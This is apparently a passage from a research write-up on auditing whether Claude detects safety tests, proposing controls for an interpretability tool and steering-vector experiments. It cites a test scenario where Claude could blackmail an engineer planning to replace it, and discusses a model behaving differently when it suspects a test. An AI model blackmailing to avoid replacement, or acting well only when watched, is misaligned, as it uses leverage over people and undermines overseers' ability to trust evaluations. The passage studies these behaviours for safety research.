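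The realism edits made tests look like ordinary requests, but the NLA also needs a control that makes ordinary requests look like tests. If its reports of suspicion became more common on those requests, either the NLA or Claude could be reacting to the format, because Claude might really mistake a multiple-choice question for a test. Telling these apart requires a sign of suspicion from the subject itself, such as the § symbol that Donnelly and colleagues trained their subject to write.

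To find out whether suspicion affects Claude's conduct, an auditor also has to measure that conduct. In one safety test, Claude could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. If it refrained because it suspected a test, using a steering vector to reduce its suspicion should make blackmail more common. The auditor would need to compare the results with those from other vectors of the same length, because any strong disturbance might weaken Claude's restraint. The auditor should also repeat the experiment with more realistic prompts, in case the steering vector directly affects Claude's willingness to blackmail.
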